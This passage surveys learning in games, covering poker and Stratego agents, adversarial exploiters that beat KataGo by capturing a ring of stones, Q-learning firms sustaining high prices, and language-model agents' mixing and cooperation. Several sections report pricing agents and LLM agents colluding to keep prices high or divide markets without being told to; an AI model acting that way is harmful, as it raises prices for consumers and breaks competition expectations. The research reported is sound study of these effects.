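The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors, and it is larger than any of the rating differences. A ranking would put A first and would not show this.

A table of win rates covers only the players in it, whereas exploitability concerns the worst possible opponent. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, average it over the two sides of a zero-sum game. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's expected payoff, the exploitability of the pair (*x*, *y*) is

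$$\frac{\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y')}{2}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±1, a pair of players who always play rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and a pair who mix evenly has 0. Calculating exploitability exactly requires covering the whole game, so in larger games researchers train an exploiter against the frozen agent instead. The exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might win more.

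### Averaging over time in poker

Two-player poker is zero-sum, so programs can approach equilibrium by averaging no-regret play. The main method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and co-authors introduced in 2007. A poker strategy has to cover a huge number of situations, each defined by the player's own cards and the bets so far, and CFR runs a separate regret-minimising rule in each one. The rule weights what an action would have earned by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that situation if the player tried to reach it. If regret is low in every situation, it is low in the whole game, so the average strategy approaches equilibrium.

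In 2015 Michael Bowling and co-authors used a variant of CFR to compute a strategy for two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. Its exploitability was less than a thousandth of the minimum bet per hand, too little to detect reliably in a lifetime of play. They didn't need to average the day-to-day strategies, because these also converged in practice. In 2017 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the version without bet limits. It used large "overbets" that, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), were not then part of top-level play.

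A program that beats people may still be easy to exploit. Lisý and Bowling (2017) reported that several strong poker programs lost more to a simple exploiter than they would have lost by folding every hand. Equilibrium play is also not tailored to profit from weak opponents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak players. The agent learned to exploit weak opponents, including ones unlike those in training, without doing worse against equilibrium opponents.

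Averaging strategies is awkward with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights doesn't average their strategies. A program can instead store all its past networks and pick one at random at the start of each game, or train another network to imitate the average. Neural versions of CFR have further problems. In the tests in *BluffJAX* (2026), for example, Deep CFR came close to equilibrium in a three-card poker game but had trouble doing so in Leduc, a slightly larger game.

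### Populations of opponents

Another remedy is to keep old versions as opponents, so that an agent can't lose the ability to beat them. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and co-authors published in 2017, builds up such a population. At each step, it computes an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a member of the population. It then trains a new agent as a best reply to that equilibrium and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the best reply is paper, so PSRO adds paper. In the equilibrium of the game with rock and paper, both players always play paper, so PSRO adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is an even mix and no new agent can gain.

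In a large game, PSRO's population may need very many members, each of which requires its own training run. Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm that double oracle, the method behind PSRO, can take exponentially many steps.

DeepMind's AlphaStar used a looser version of the idea for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its league contained main agents, frozen copies of past agents, and exploiters that trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Main agents played difficult opponents more often. For example, if the chance of drawing an opponent is proportional to the square of its win rate, an opponent that wins 60% of games comes up 36 times as often as one that wins 10%. In 2019 AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top level, and ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

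Leagues don't guarantee low exploitability, however. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in tests on a Street Fighter game, new exploiters learned to beat league-trained agents about 94% of the time, compared with 99% for agents trained without an opposing learner. This league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, but the tests show that training against a population can give little protection.

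### Regularised learning in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the identity of an opponent's piece only in battle. The pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so search methods designed for poker require far too much computation.

In 2022 Julien Perolat and co-authors at DeepMind presented DeepNash, which uses regularisation instead of averaging and updates its reference policy each time training settles. It won 84% of its ranked games against expert players on the Gravon website and reached the site's all-time top three, but it did not surpass the best humans.

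Keeping one fixed reference is simpler but leaves a permanent error. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes this about magnetic mirror descent, a method by Samuel Sokota and co-authors, when the reference is always an even mix. In the zero-sum version of lopsided matching pennies, for example, both players should play heads 25% of the time. If the penalty is 0.1 times the relative entropy between a player's mix and an even one, learning settles at about 28% for Row and 23% for Column, with an average exploitability of about 0.03.

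Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, reduce this error by weakening the regularisation penalty over time. Their Stratego program, Ataraxos, starts with strong regularisation and large updates and gradually reduces both. The agent stays weak if the regularisation falls too slowly. If it falls too fast, the agent improves quickly at first but stops mixing enough, learns little more and often becomes easy to exploit. Before each move, Ataraxos also samples possible identities for the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves and makes one more regularised update to its policy.

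Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. This was the first superhuman result in Stratego. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. The main training run used 16 graphics processors for a week, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that it used about 1/500 as much computing as DeepNash's and 1/30 as many games.

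We don't know how close Ataraxos is to equilibrium. Nobody can compute exploitability for a game as large as Stratego, and one expert playing 20 games is much worse at finding weaknesses to exploit than a program that can play millions.

### Do agents need game-theoretic methods?

Rudolph and colleagues doubted the assumption, held by many researchers for years, that ordinary policy-gradient methods could not work in games with hidden information. Like magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method from single-agent problems, favours actions with high payoffs, penalises departures from an even mix and limits the size of each update.

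One study compared seven methods on five games for which exact exploitability could be computed: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or Hex in which players don't see each other's moves. It tried 50 settings of each method on each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds, for 7,000 runs in total. PPO and two similar methods did best and were roughly equal. PSRO and a neural version of CFR were mostly uncompetitive, while DeepNash's method and neural fictitious play matched the best methods only occasionally.

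The starting settings of the policy-gradient methods in this comparison gave much more weight to randomness than is usual in single-agent problems. This works as regularisation, so the methods differ from the naive self-play that fails in rock-paper-scissors. The experiment therefore suggests that a simple form of regularisation can replace more elaborate methods.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each rival approach, and they stopped every run after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the methods were still improving. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that these games require little exploration, so good strategies are easy to find by chance. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement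 Learning* (2026) reports a method with over 15% lower exploitability than PPO and magnetic mirror descent in its own tests.

Plain self-play also did well in a larger game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a war game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The agent played better with a running average of its network's weights than with the latest weights. Sokota and colleagues likewise found that averaged weights did as well as the latest weights or better, and that their results varied less between runs. Averaging weights only approximates averaging strategies, but the approximation seems useful when the networks come from nearby points in one training run.

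*GARIP* (2026) tested regularisation on several board games and found that it helped where naive self-play cycled. But naive self-play didn't cycle in Animal Shogi, a miniature Japanese chess, and there the naive agents were the hardest to exploit, with new opponents beating them only 25% of the time.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go players see the whole board and take turns, so nobody needs to randomise. Working backwards from the end of the game would give an optimal move in every position, and two players who made those moves would be in a pure equilibrium. But Go is far too large for this calculation. Programs such as AlphaZero instead combine self-play with a search over possible continuations. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo, an earlier program of this kind, beat human champions.

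KataGo is a freely available program of the same type that plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and co-authors froze a copy of it and trained an opponent only to beat that copy. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer save it. The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. The three therefore form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. A strong amateur on the team also learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

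Self-play had missed this because both copies of KataGo had the same weakness, so neither exploited it. Similarly, a player who uses the wrong mix in lopsided matching pennies loses nothing until the opponent responds, but in Go a better reply may be extremely hard to find.

KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and co-authors, including Wang and Gleave, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds. The other used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. Adding positions and training in rounds both protected well against known attacks. But newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against KataGo with the added positions, 81% against the version trained in rounds and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the successful attacks again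 involved capturing a ring of stones.

These results show that an agent can be far stronger than every human and still very far from equilibrium, even when the equilibrium is pure. They don't prove that more training would fail to reach it. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent could also be very far from equilibrium, since nobody has reported a comparable attack on either.

### Learning to set prices

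Firms that set prices may earn more by staying away from equilibrium, whereas agents in zero-sum games that do so leave themselves open to losses. Many simulations of pricing use Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit, *Q*(*s*, *a*), from charging each price *a* in each situation *s*. The firm usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

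Timo Klein (2021) applied Q-learning to the Maskin–Tirole model, in which two firms take turns setting prices. Production is free, customers buy 1 − *p* units at price *p*, and the cheaper firm gets all of them. The possible prices are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and so on up to 1. After a firm sets a price, it earns *π* in that round and *π*′ in the next, when its rival moves, and then updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\pi'+\delta^2\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

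Here *α* = 0.3 is the learning rate, *δ* = 0.95 is the weight on the next round's profit, and *s*′ is the situation the firm faces at its next move. Each of Klein's firms based its price only on its rival's last price. On average the firms earned well above the competitive benchmark, and with a finer grid of prices, their prices often moved in Edgeworth-like cycles.

Averages can hide very different behaviour. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* (2026), Siegieda repeated Klein's simulation 1,000 times for each of three memory settings and sorted the runs by their final prices. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome. The last row gives the average price across all runs, calculated from the group averages.

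| Outcome | Each firm remembers its rival's last price | One firm has no memory | One firm also remembers its own last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/2, the monopoly price | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Both charge 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Incomplete Edgeworth cycle | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average price | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

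In an incomplete cycle, the firms undercut each other but raise their prices again well before reaching the competitive floor. When the firms had equal memories, each earned about 0.094 a round in these cycles. Each would earn 0.125 at the monopoly price and about 0.061 in the most competitive equilibrium of the alternating game. When only one firm remembered its own last price, it earned 0.132 in the cycles and its rival 0.059.

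Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. Unequal memory made cycles rarer, but when one firm had no memory, the average price fell by almost half. In most of those runs, both firms ended up charging 1/6. This is a strict equilibrium if the firms choose prices simultaneously in a single round, because a firm would earn nothing by charging less and sell nothing by charging more.

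### Other algorithms come closer to equilibrium

High prices result partly from simple Q-learning. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares Q-learning with PPO and with deep Q-networks, which replace its table of values with a neural network. In several models of price competition between two firms, both newer methods generally reached lower prices, closer to the Nash equilibrium. They also quickly outperformed Q-learning agents that had trained beforehand. Prices tended to be lower still when the two firms used different methods.

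Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, studied simpler "bandit" rules, which use only the profit from the price charged. They proved that mean-based rules, such as multiplicative weights, converge to prices at or near equilibrium. The proof covers firms with equal costs that set prices simultaneously, when demand is linear or all customers buy from the cheapest seller up to some limit.

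We can see why this happens on Klein's grid if we leave out the price of zero. A price of 1 never earns anything, whereas 1/6 always earns at least 0.069, so both firms stop charging 1. After that, 5/6 can earn at most 0.069, by splitting the market with a rival who also charges 5/6, but 1/6 would earn 0.139 against that rival. The firms therefore drop 5/6, then 2/3, and so on until only 1/6 is left. The argument depends on the equilibrium being pure, so it wouldn't work in a market where sellers have to mix.

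In their experiments, most bandit rules converged, including some that the proof doesn't cover. The main exception was upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the estimated profit of prices it has rarely tried. When all sellers used identical versions of UCB, prices stayed high. UCB doesn't randomise, so identical copies can try the same prices at about the same time. Each then learns what a price earns when its rival matches it, and the monopoly price looks best. Mixing UCB with other rules brought prices down quickly, and according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, the effect disappears as the number of sellers grows. Bichler and colleagues' preprint also lists identical Q-learners as an exception.

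### Learned punishment or unfinished learning?

Emilio Calvano and co-authors argued in 2020 that their Q-learning firms kept prices high by learning to punish price cuts. If so, the firms may have found an equilibrium of the repeated game, in which neither gains by undercutting the other. Alternatively, they may not yet have learned that a lower price would earn them more profit.

In their main model, two firms choose simultaneously from 15 prices and remember both prices from the last round. Each firm would earn 0.223 a round in the one-round equilibrium and 0.338 if both charged the monopoly price. The trained firms earned the equilibrium profit plus 70–90% of the difference. When Calvano and co-authors forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both returned to their earlier prices after about five to seven rounds.

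den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, accept that prices were high but dispute the explanation. They show that strategies that do not reward cooperation or punish price cuts can produce the same pattern after a forced cut. In a version with only two prices, the firms did not systematically learn collusive strategies, and a substantial share of the high prices came from strategies that were not collusive equilibria. A simple alternative algorithm could also do much better than Q-learning against the same opponent, so a firm would have good reason to switch.

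In *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) explain how unfinished learning can raise prices even when firms have no memory. Early on, random experiments make the estimated profit of low prices too high. When a firm undercuts its rival, it earns less than it expected and lowers its estimate for that price. Eventually both firms jump back to higher prices and start undercutting again. If they happen to choose the same high price when experiments have become rare, the estimate for that price rises while the other estimates don't change, so both firms keep charging it. Xu and Zhao prove that if firms keep experimenting at a very low rate for long enough, they spend almost all their time at the strict equilibrium. But the proof covers only firms without memory, so it can't rule out learned punishment in Calvano's model.

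Siegieda's results support the same conclusion for one of the three settings. When one firm had no memory, about 26% of runs still ended at prices above 1/6. A firm without memory can't have learned to punish a price cut, because its price doesn't depend on what its rival did. If it charges 1/2, its rival could raise its own profit from 0.125 to 0.222 a round by cutting its price from 1/2 to 1/3. These high prices therefore reflect unfinished learning. The firm without memory would probably change its price after losing sales for a while, but that would be further learning rather than a punishment it had already learned.

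Calvano's firms needed between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle. In 2018, the price of an average product on Amazon reportedly changed about every ten minutes. At one round per price change, 400,000 rounds would take more than seven years in a real market. Firms could train their software in simulations first to avoid this wait, but they would then face rivals whose software had trained separately.

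Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, modeled that case as a game in which each firm chooses a trained policy and a rule for updating it. When firms had equal costs, this game had at least one equilibrium with high prices for every type of algorithm they tested. With Q-learning, collusion weakened when the firms had fewer rounds together and fell substantially when their costs differed. They found no evidence that the pairs of trained policies included credible threats, which are punishments a firm would want to carry out. So a firm can rationally choose software that keeps prices high even if the software hasn't learned punishments for price cuts that would make high prices an equilibrium from every starting point.

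## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in the previous section learned by playing one game millions of times. Large language models learned mainly from text and usually have no such practice. An experimenter describes the game in a written prompt and asks for a move. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore produce different moves, though not necessarily with the probabilities that a mixed equilibrium requires.

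To play a mixed equilibrium well over many rounds, a model has to calculate the right probabilities, choose actions with those probabilities and respond to the opponent's play. Many studies test these abilities together, but a model can have one without the others.

### Knowing the mix and playing it

In 2024 Xu and co-authors reported that GPT-4 correctly gave the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors as playing each move one-third of the time, then chose rock in 67 of 100 separate trials. An opponent who always played paper would have won 67 rounds and lost at most 33. In *The Illusion of Randomness* (2025), Guo, Lv and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 20 models, from GPT-3.5 to reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They prompted each model to work out the Nash equilibrium and then choose one action. Each model played 100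 games, each in a new conversation, so it could not see its earlier choices.

All 20 models stated the equilibrium correctly, but most were far from playing it. Guo and colleagues measured the distance by adding up the gaps between each action's frequency and one-third, then halving the total. This gives 0 for even play and 0.667 for always choosing the same action. Choosing each action at random with equal probability would score about 0.06 over 100 games, because the frequencies vary by chance. GPT-4-turbo came closest, at 0.107. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.397, Claude 3.7 0.637, and Qwen-2.5-Max 0.667.

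The models' uneven choices may not come from a preference for words that are common in their training data. Most models favoured "rock", although "paper" is more common in all seven text collections that Guo and colleagues checked. Choices were also uneven when meaningless ten-letter strings replaced the names of the actions.

The order of the options had a clearer effect. Given seven meaningless strings, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 each picked the first more than 70% of the time, compared with 14% under even mixing. GPT-4.5 tended to choose whatever beats the first action listed, apparently because it treated that action as the opponent's likely move. Order isn't the whole explanation either, since 11 of the 20 models favoured rock in all six possible orders. Using a larger model from the same family didn't help, nor did changing the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is drawn.

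### Following a given mix

Always playing rock is not obviously a mistake in this experiment. Because of the indifference problem, a reply can work out the equilibrium of a single game and then settle on rock without making a logical error. Always playing rock still matters in practice, because many people use the same model, and an opponent who has played against one copy can predict what the next will play.

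In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the economist Joshua Foster (not the Dean Foster of the learning proofs) found replies in which models reasoned in just this way. He tested six models on Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies, which changes only Row's top-left prize. In equilibrium, Row plays top half the time whatever the prize. When the models reasoned before answering and the prize was largest, they chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, much like the 96% of Goeree and Holt's students. Foster read a sample of the replies. In all those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all of Claude Haiku 5.5's as Column, the model calculated the equilibrium mix and then gave a reason for choosing a single action, such as "But since I have to pick one."

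In the symmetric version, all six models, playing as Row, almost always chose whichever action came first in the prompt. Foster had put top first in half the prompts, so the models played top about half the time on average, which looked like equilibrium play. If every prompt had used the same order, their play would have been nearly pure.

To test whether models can mix when they have a clear reason to, Foster removed the game. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 2/3, and another letter otherwise. With reasoning switched on, Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time the probabilities were unequal. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, although the stated probabilities implied about 166. So indifference can't be the only problem, because these models also failed to mix when the prompt told them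 which probabilities to use.

Guo and colleagues avoided repeated rounds because a model that sees its past choices can even them out artificially. Foster confirmed this. When models made ten choices in a row at even odds and could see the earlier ones, five of the six used each letter about half the time. But they switched letters from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time, an extreme form of the excessive switching found in people. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coin tosses would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

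### Deciding to use a random number

Drawing a random number outside the model almost completely solves the sampling problem. Foster offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The fourth column shows how often models used the tool in matching pennies when Row's top-left prize was above its symmetric level.

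| Model | Error in following a stated mix, no tool | Error in following a stated mix, with tool | Use of the tool in the game | Error in the game, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% at the largest prize | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
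| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

Without the tool, the errors are about what we would expect from a model that never mixes. Always choosing the more likely letter gives an average error of 15.4 points over the nine probabilities Foster used, even if the model splits its choices evenly when the probability is one half. With the tool, the errors in following a stated mix are no larger, or only slightly larger, than chance would cause in samples of this size.

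The game was harder because the prompt didn't tell the models to randomise. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of symmetric games. When one prize was larger, it rarely used the tool and kept choosing the action with that prize. Nemotron drew numbers nearly every time but still played the wrong mix as Column. Foster estimated that, against four of the models, an opponent who had studied the model's earlier replies could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, the estimated gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

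Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had separated deciding to randomise from actually doing so in a less familiar game. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and races each of them once, one at a time. The faster horse in each race wins a point, and a tie splits the point. If one player picks at random from their remaining horses, each of the other player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the seven. Every order of play then earns the other player 3.5 points on average, so both players picking at random is an equilibrium. Before each race, every model received a random pick that it could use or ignore.

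Five models from 2025 played ten tournaments against each opponent. The two weaker models mostly ignored the random picks whatever the prompt. The three stronger ones used the picks more when the prompt stated that random play was an equilibrium, though they may only have been following a hint. Under a prompt that told the story behind the game and encouraged clever play, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium but later doubted it.

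The stronger models stopped randomising against weaker opponents and won more often, which suggests that they could adapt to predictable play. The change was sensible, since random play earns only half the points against any opponent. Yang's evidence is weak, however, because each pair played only ten tournaments.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Most experiments on repeated play use games with a pure equilibrium, where the models don't need to randomise. An early example, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), reported that models acting as firms in markets for several goods divided the goods among themselves without being told to collude.

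Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied two such games with Google's Gemini Pro. In one, the Cournot game, two firms choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each earns its own quantity times $15 - x_1 - x_2$. The one-round game has only one equilibrium, in which both firms choose 5 and earn 25 each. If both chose 3.75, each would earn about 28.1. The agents began at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75.

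The experimenters then forced one firm to raise its quantity to 5.625, the best reply to 3.75. The other firm responded by raising its own quantity to 5, and returned to 3.75 when its rival dropped to 2.5. Cooperation also faded near the end of the game, and in the last round an agent played an exact best reply.

In the other game, two bidders share a resource worth 2 to each of them. Each gets a share proportional to its bid and pays that bid. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. The agents learned to bid low, but their prompt contained advice to bid well below the Nash equilibrium and punish opponents who took advantage, along with an explanation that lower bids would help everyone. The result is therefore much weaker evidence that the model would come up with a cooperative plan than that it can follow one. It is less clear how much guidance the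 agents had in the Cournot game.

Other prompts led to different behaviour. Agents instructed to maximise profit in the current round only converged to the Nash equilibrium. Play was unstable when the prompt omitted the number of rounds. It was also erratic in larger groups when agents saw only the total of everyone's choices, even though the total is all they need to calculate a best reply.

Yao and colleagues attribute the cooperation to a concern for fairness, citing the agents' written reasoning and a formula that adds weights for other players' profits and for equality between players. But a single choice per round can't determine two weights, so many explanations would fit. A concern for fairness should also appear in games played only once. But Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in one-round social dilemmas such as the prisoner's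 dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both would do better by cooperating. Expectations about future rounds may therefore explain more of the cooperation than fairness does.

### Can reasoning agents converge?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language models can reach equilibrium in repeated games without special training. The proof builds on Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about Bayesian players, but allows for agents that don't always play a best reply to their beliefs. Such an agent draws one guess about the opponent's strategy, with likelier guesses drawn more often, and plays a best reply to it.

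With payoffs between 0 and 1, drawing a guess lowers the agent's expected payoff, compared with a best reply, by at most the probability that two separate draws would differ. If the agent gives one guess a probability of 90% and another 10%, this limit is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. As the evidence increasingly favours one guess, the agent's play approaches a best reply, and the players approach an equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

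The theorem requires each agent to consider a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one. The wrong strategies on the list must remain distinguishable from the true one as play goes on, and every strategy must always give each action at least some minimum probability. This last condition is hard to meet because an agent whose beliefs have settled gives almost no probability to inferior actions. Kang suggests adding small random trembles. But if the agents' actual play includes trembles of a fixed size, they can generally get only within some distance of equilibrium.

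The most important assumption for mixed equilibria is a restriction on the game. Suppose a player announces a single action and the opponent plays a best reply. Kang excludes games in which every player would get less this way than they could always get by responding to the opponent's mix. The theorem therefore doesn't cover lopsided matching pennies. Row would get 0 after announcing either side of the coin, but can always get at least 3/4 by responding to Column's mix. Column would also get 0, compared with at least 1/2. Kang informally describes the restriction as excluding games without a pure equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors.

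All five games in Kang's simulations have a pure equilibrium. They are the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game called battle of the sexes, a game about shop promotions, one about helping someone who may not work, and one about selling goods of uncertain quality. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each game for 200 rounds, with 20 runs per condition. Kang compared the plain model with two procedures. In one, the model predicted the opponent's next move and played a best reply to it. In the other, the model guessed the opponent's whole strategy, and the procedure simulated possible replies over future rounds and chose the best.

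The first test measured how often both players' actions in rounds 161–180 matched either a one-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. Agents that predicted the next move scored 100% in all five games, and agents that planned ahead scored 88% to 100%. The plain model scored between 60% and 65% in three games and zero in the other two. In every game except the promotion game, two of the four possible outcomes count as successes, so players who tossed coins would score 50%, which makes these scores less impressive.

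In a stricter test, the prompt told both agents to expect a particular cooperative strategy from each other. Agents that planned ahead stayed on the cooperative path at least 92% of the time. Agents that predicted only the next move succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma but scored zero in the other four games, and the plain model scored zero in all five. This tests whether agents can stay in a cooperative equilibrium once they expect it, which is easier than finding one.

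### How far the two findings conflict

Yao and colleagues report that their agents tend not to converge to Nash equilibrium, while Kang reports that reasoning agents do. They disagree partly because they count different outcomes as equilibria. Yao and colleagues compare play with the equilibrium of a single round, whereas Kang also counts cooperation that the threat of future punishment can sustain.

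Suppose the Cournot game had no known end, and both firms would go back to producing 5 forever if either broke the agreement. A firm that deviated from 3.75 would earn 31.6 once instead of 28.1, and 25 in every later round. Deviating wouldn't pay if the firm valued profit in the next round at more than about 53% of profit now, so both firms producing 3.75 could be equilibrium behaviour by Kang's standard. But when the players know which round is last, reasoning backwards from it leads to 5 in every round, and the agents followed this logic only near the end.

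In both studies, agents that look one round ahead can reach a one-round equilibrium. But in Kang's proof for agents that predict the next move, every player uses a pure action in every round. Two such agents, like Bayesian players who never randomise, could never reach a one-round equilibrium in matching pennies, because its only equilibrium is mixed. Neither study tests whether language models learn a mixed equilibrium.

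### Familiar games and fixed weights

Rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model may state their equilibria from memory without being able to compute a new one. Yang's horse race reduces this problem. Foster's prompts use neutral letters, but two of his three prize levels have the same payoff ratios as Goeree and Holt's games, whose results may be in the training data. The third level was not in Goeree and Holt's experiment, and Gemma 4 still chose top in every reply to at least 29 of the 36 versions of the prompt, so memory of the published results is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

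Learning also means something different in these experiments. The models' weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, so the models can adapt only through the record of play in the prompt, as Yang points out. In effect, each model is a fixed rule that turns a history into a probability for each action. Hart and Mas-Colell proved an impossibility result for players who remember only recent rounds. It applies here if the prompt holds only a fixed number of recent rounds and the agent doesn't know its opponent's payoffs. An agent that could keep notes might avoid this limit.

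Foster tested models current in late 2026, but only in games played once. We know of no test in which models this recent repeatedly play a game with only mixed equilibria. Foster leaves open whether adaptive opponents would learn to exploit the biases he found.

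## Predictions that do not assume equilibrium

If players don't settle at an equilibrium, a forecaster can still try to predict which actions they will end up using, how often, and how much they will earn. Some methods need only the payoff table, while others also need records of past choices.

A made-up game shows how the methods differ. Row and Column each choose A, B or C. If neither chooses C, Row wants to match and Column wants to differ, as in matching pennies. If both choose C, each earns 2. If only one player chooses C, each loses 1.

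| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays C | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |

### Three equilibria

Both players choosing C is a strict equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone gets −1 instead of 2. In another equilibrium, both play A half the time and B half the time. Each earns 1.5 on average and would get −1 by switching to C.

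In the remaining equilibrium, both players use all three actions. Let Column play A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. Row expects 3*a* − *c* from A, 3*b* − *c* from B and 2*c* − *a* − *b* from C. These payoffs are equal only if *a* = *b* and 5*a* = 3*c*, which gives probabilities of 3/11, 3/11 and 5/11. Column's payoffs lead to the same mix for Row, and each player earns 4/11, or about 0.36.

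This last equilibrium is unstable. If both players raise their probability of C from 5/11 (about 45%) to 50% and split the rest evenly, C earns 0.5 and the other actions 0.25, so both have reason to play C more often. If they lower it to 40%, C earns 0.2 and the others 0.5, so both have reason to play C less often.

### Sink equilibria

We can see where players are likely to end up by listing the moves that would raise one player's payoff while the other stays put:

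| Current outcome (Row, Column) | Improving moves |
|---|---|
| A, A | Column to B |
| A, B | Row to B |
| B, B | Column to A |
| B, A | Row to A |
| C, C | None |
| A, C or B, C | Row to C; Column to A or B |
| C, A or C, B | Column to C; Row to A or B |

If each outcome is a dot and each improving move is an arrow, the graph has two traps. One is (C, C), which no arrow leaves. The other is the cycle of four outcomes in which both players use only A and B. From the other four outcomes, arrows lead to both traps.

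Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, called such a trap a sink equilibrium. It is a set of outcomes in which players can get from any outcome to any other but can never leave the set. A strict equilibrium is a sink with one outcome. Every finite game has at least one sink, so sinks share the main attraction of mixed equilibria, guaranteed existence, without requiring anyone to randomise in exact proportions. Goemans and colleagues drew arrows only for best replies, while later researchers usually include every improving move. In the A-B-C game, both versions have the same two sinks.

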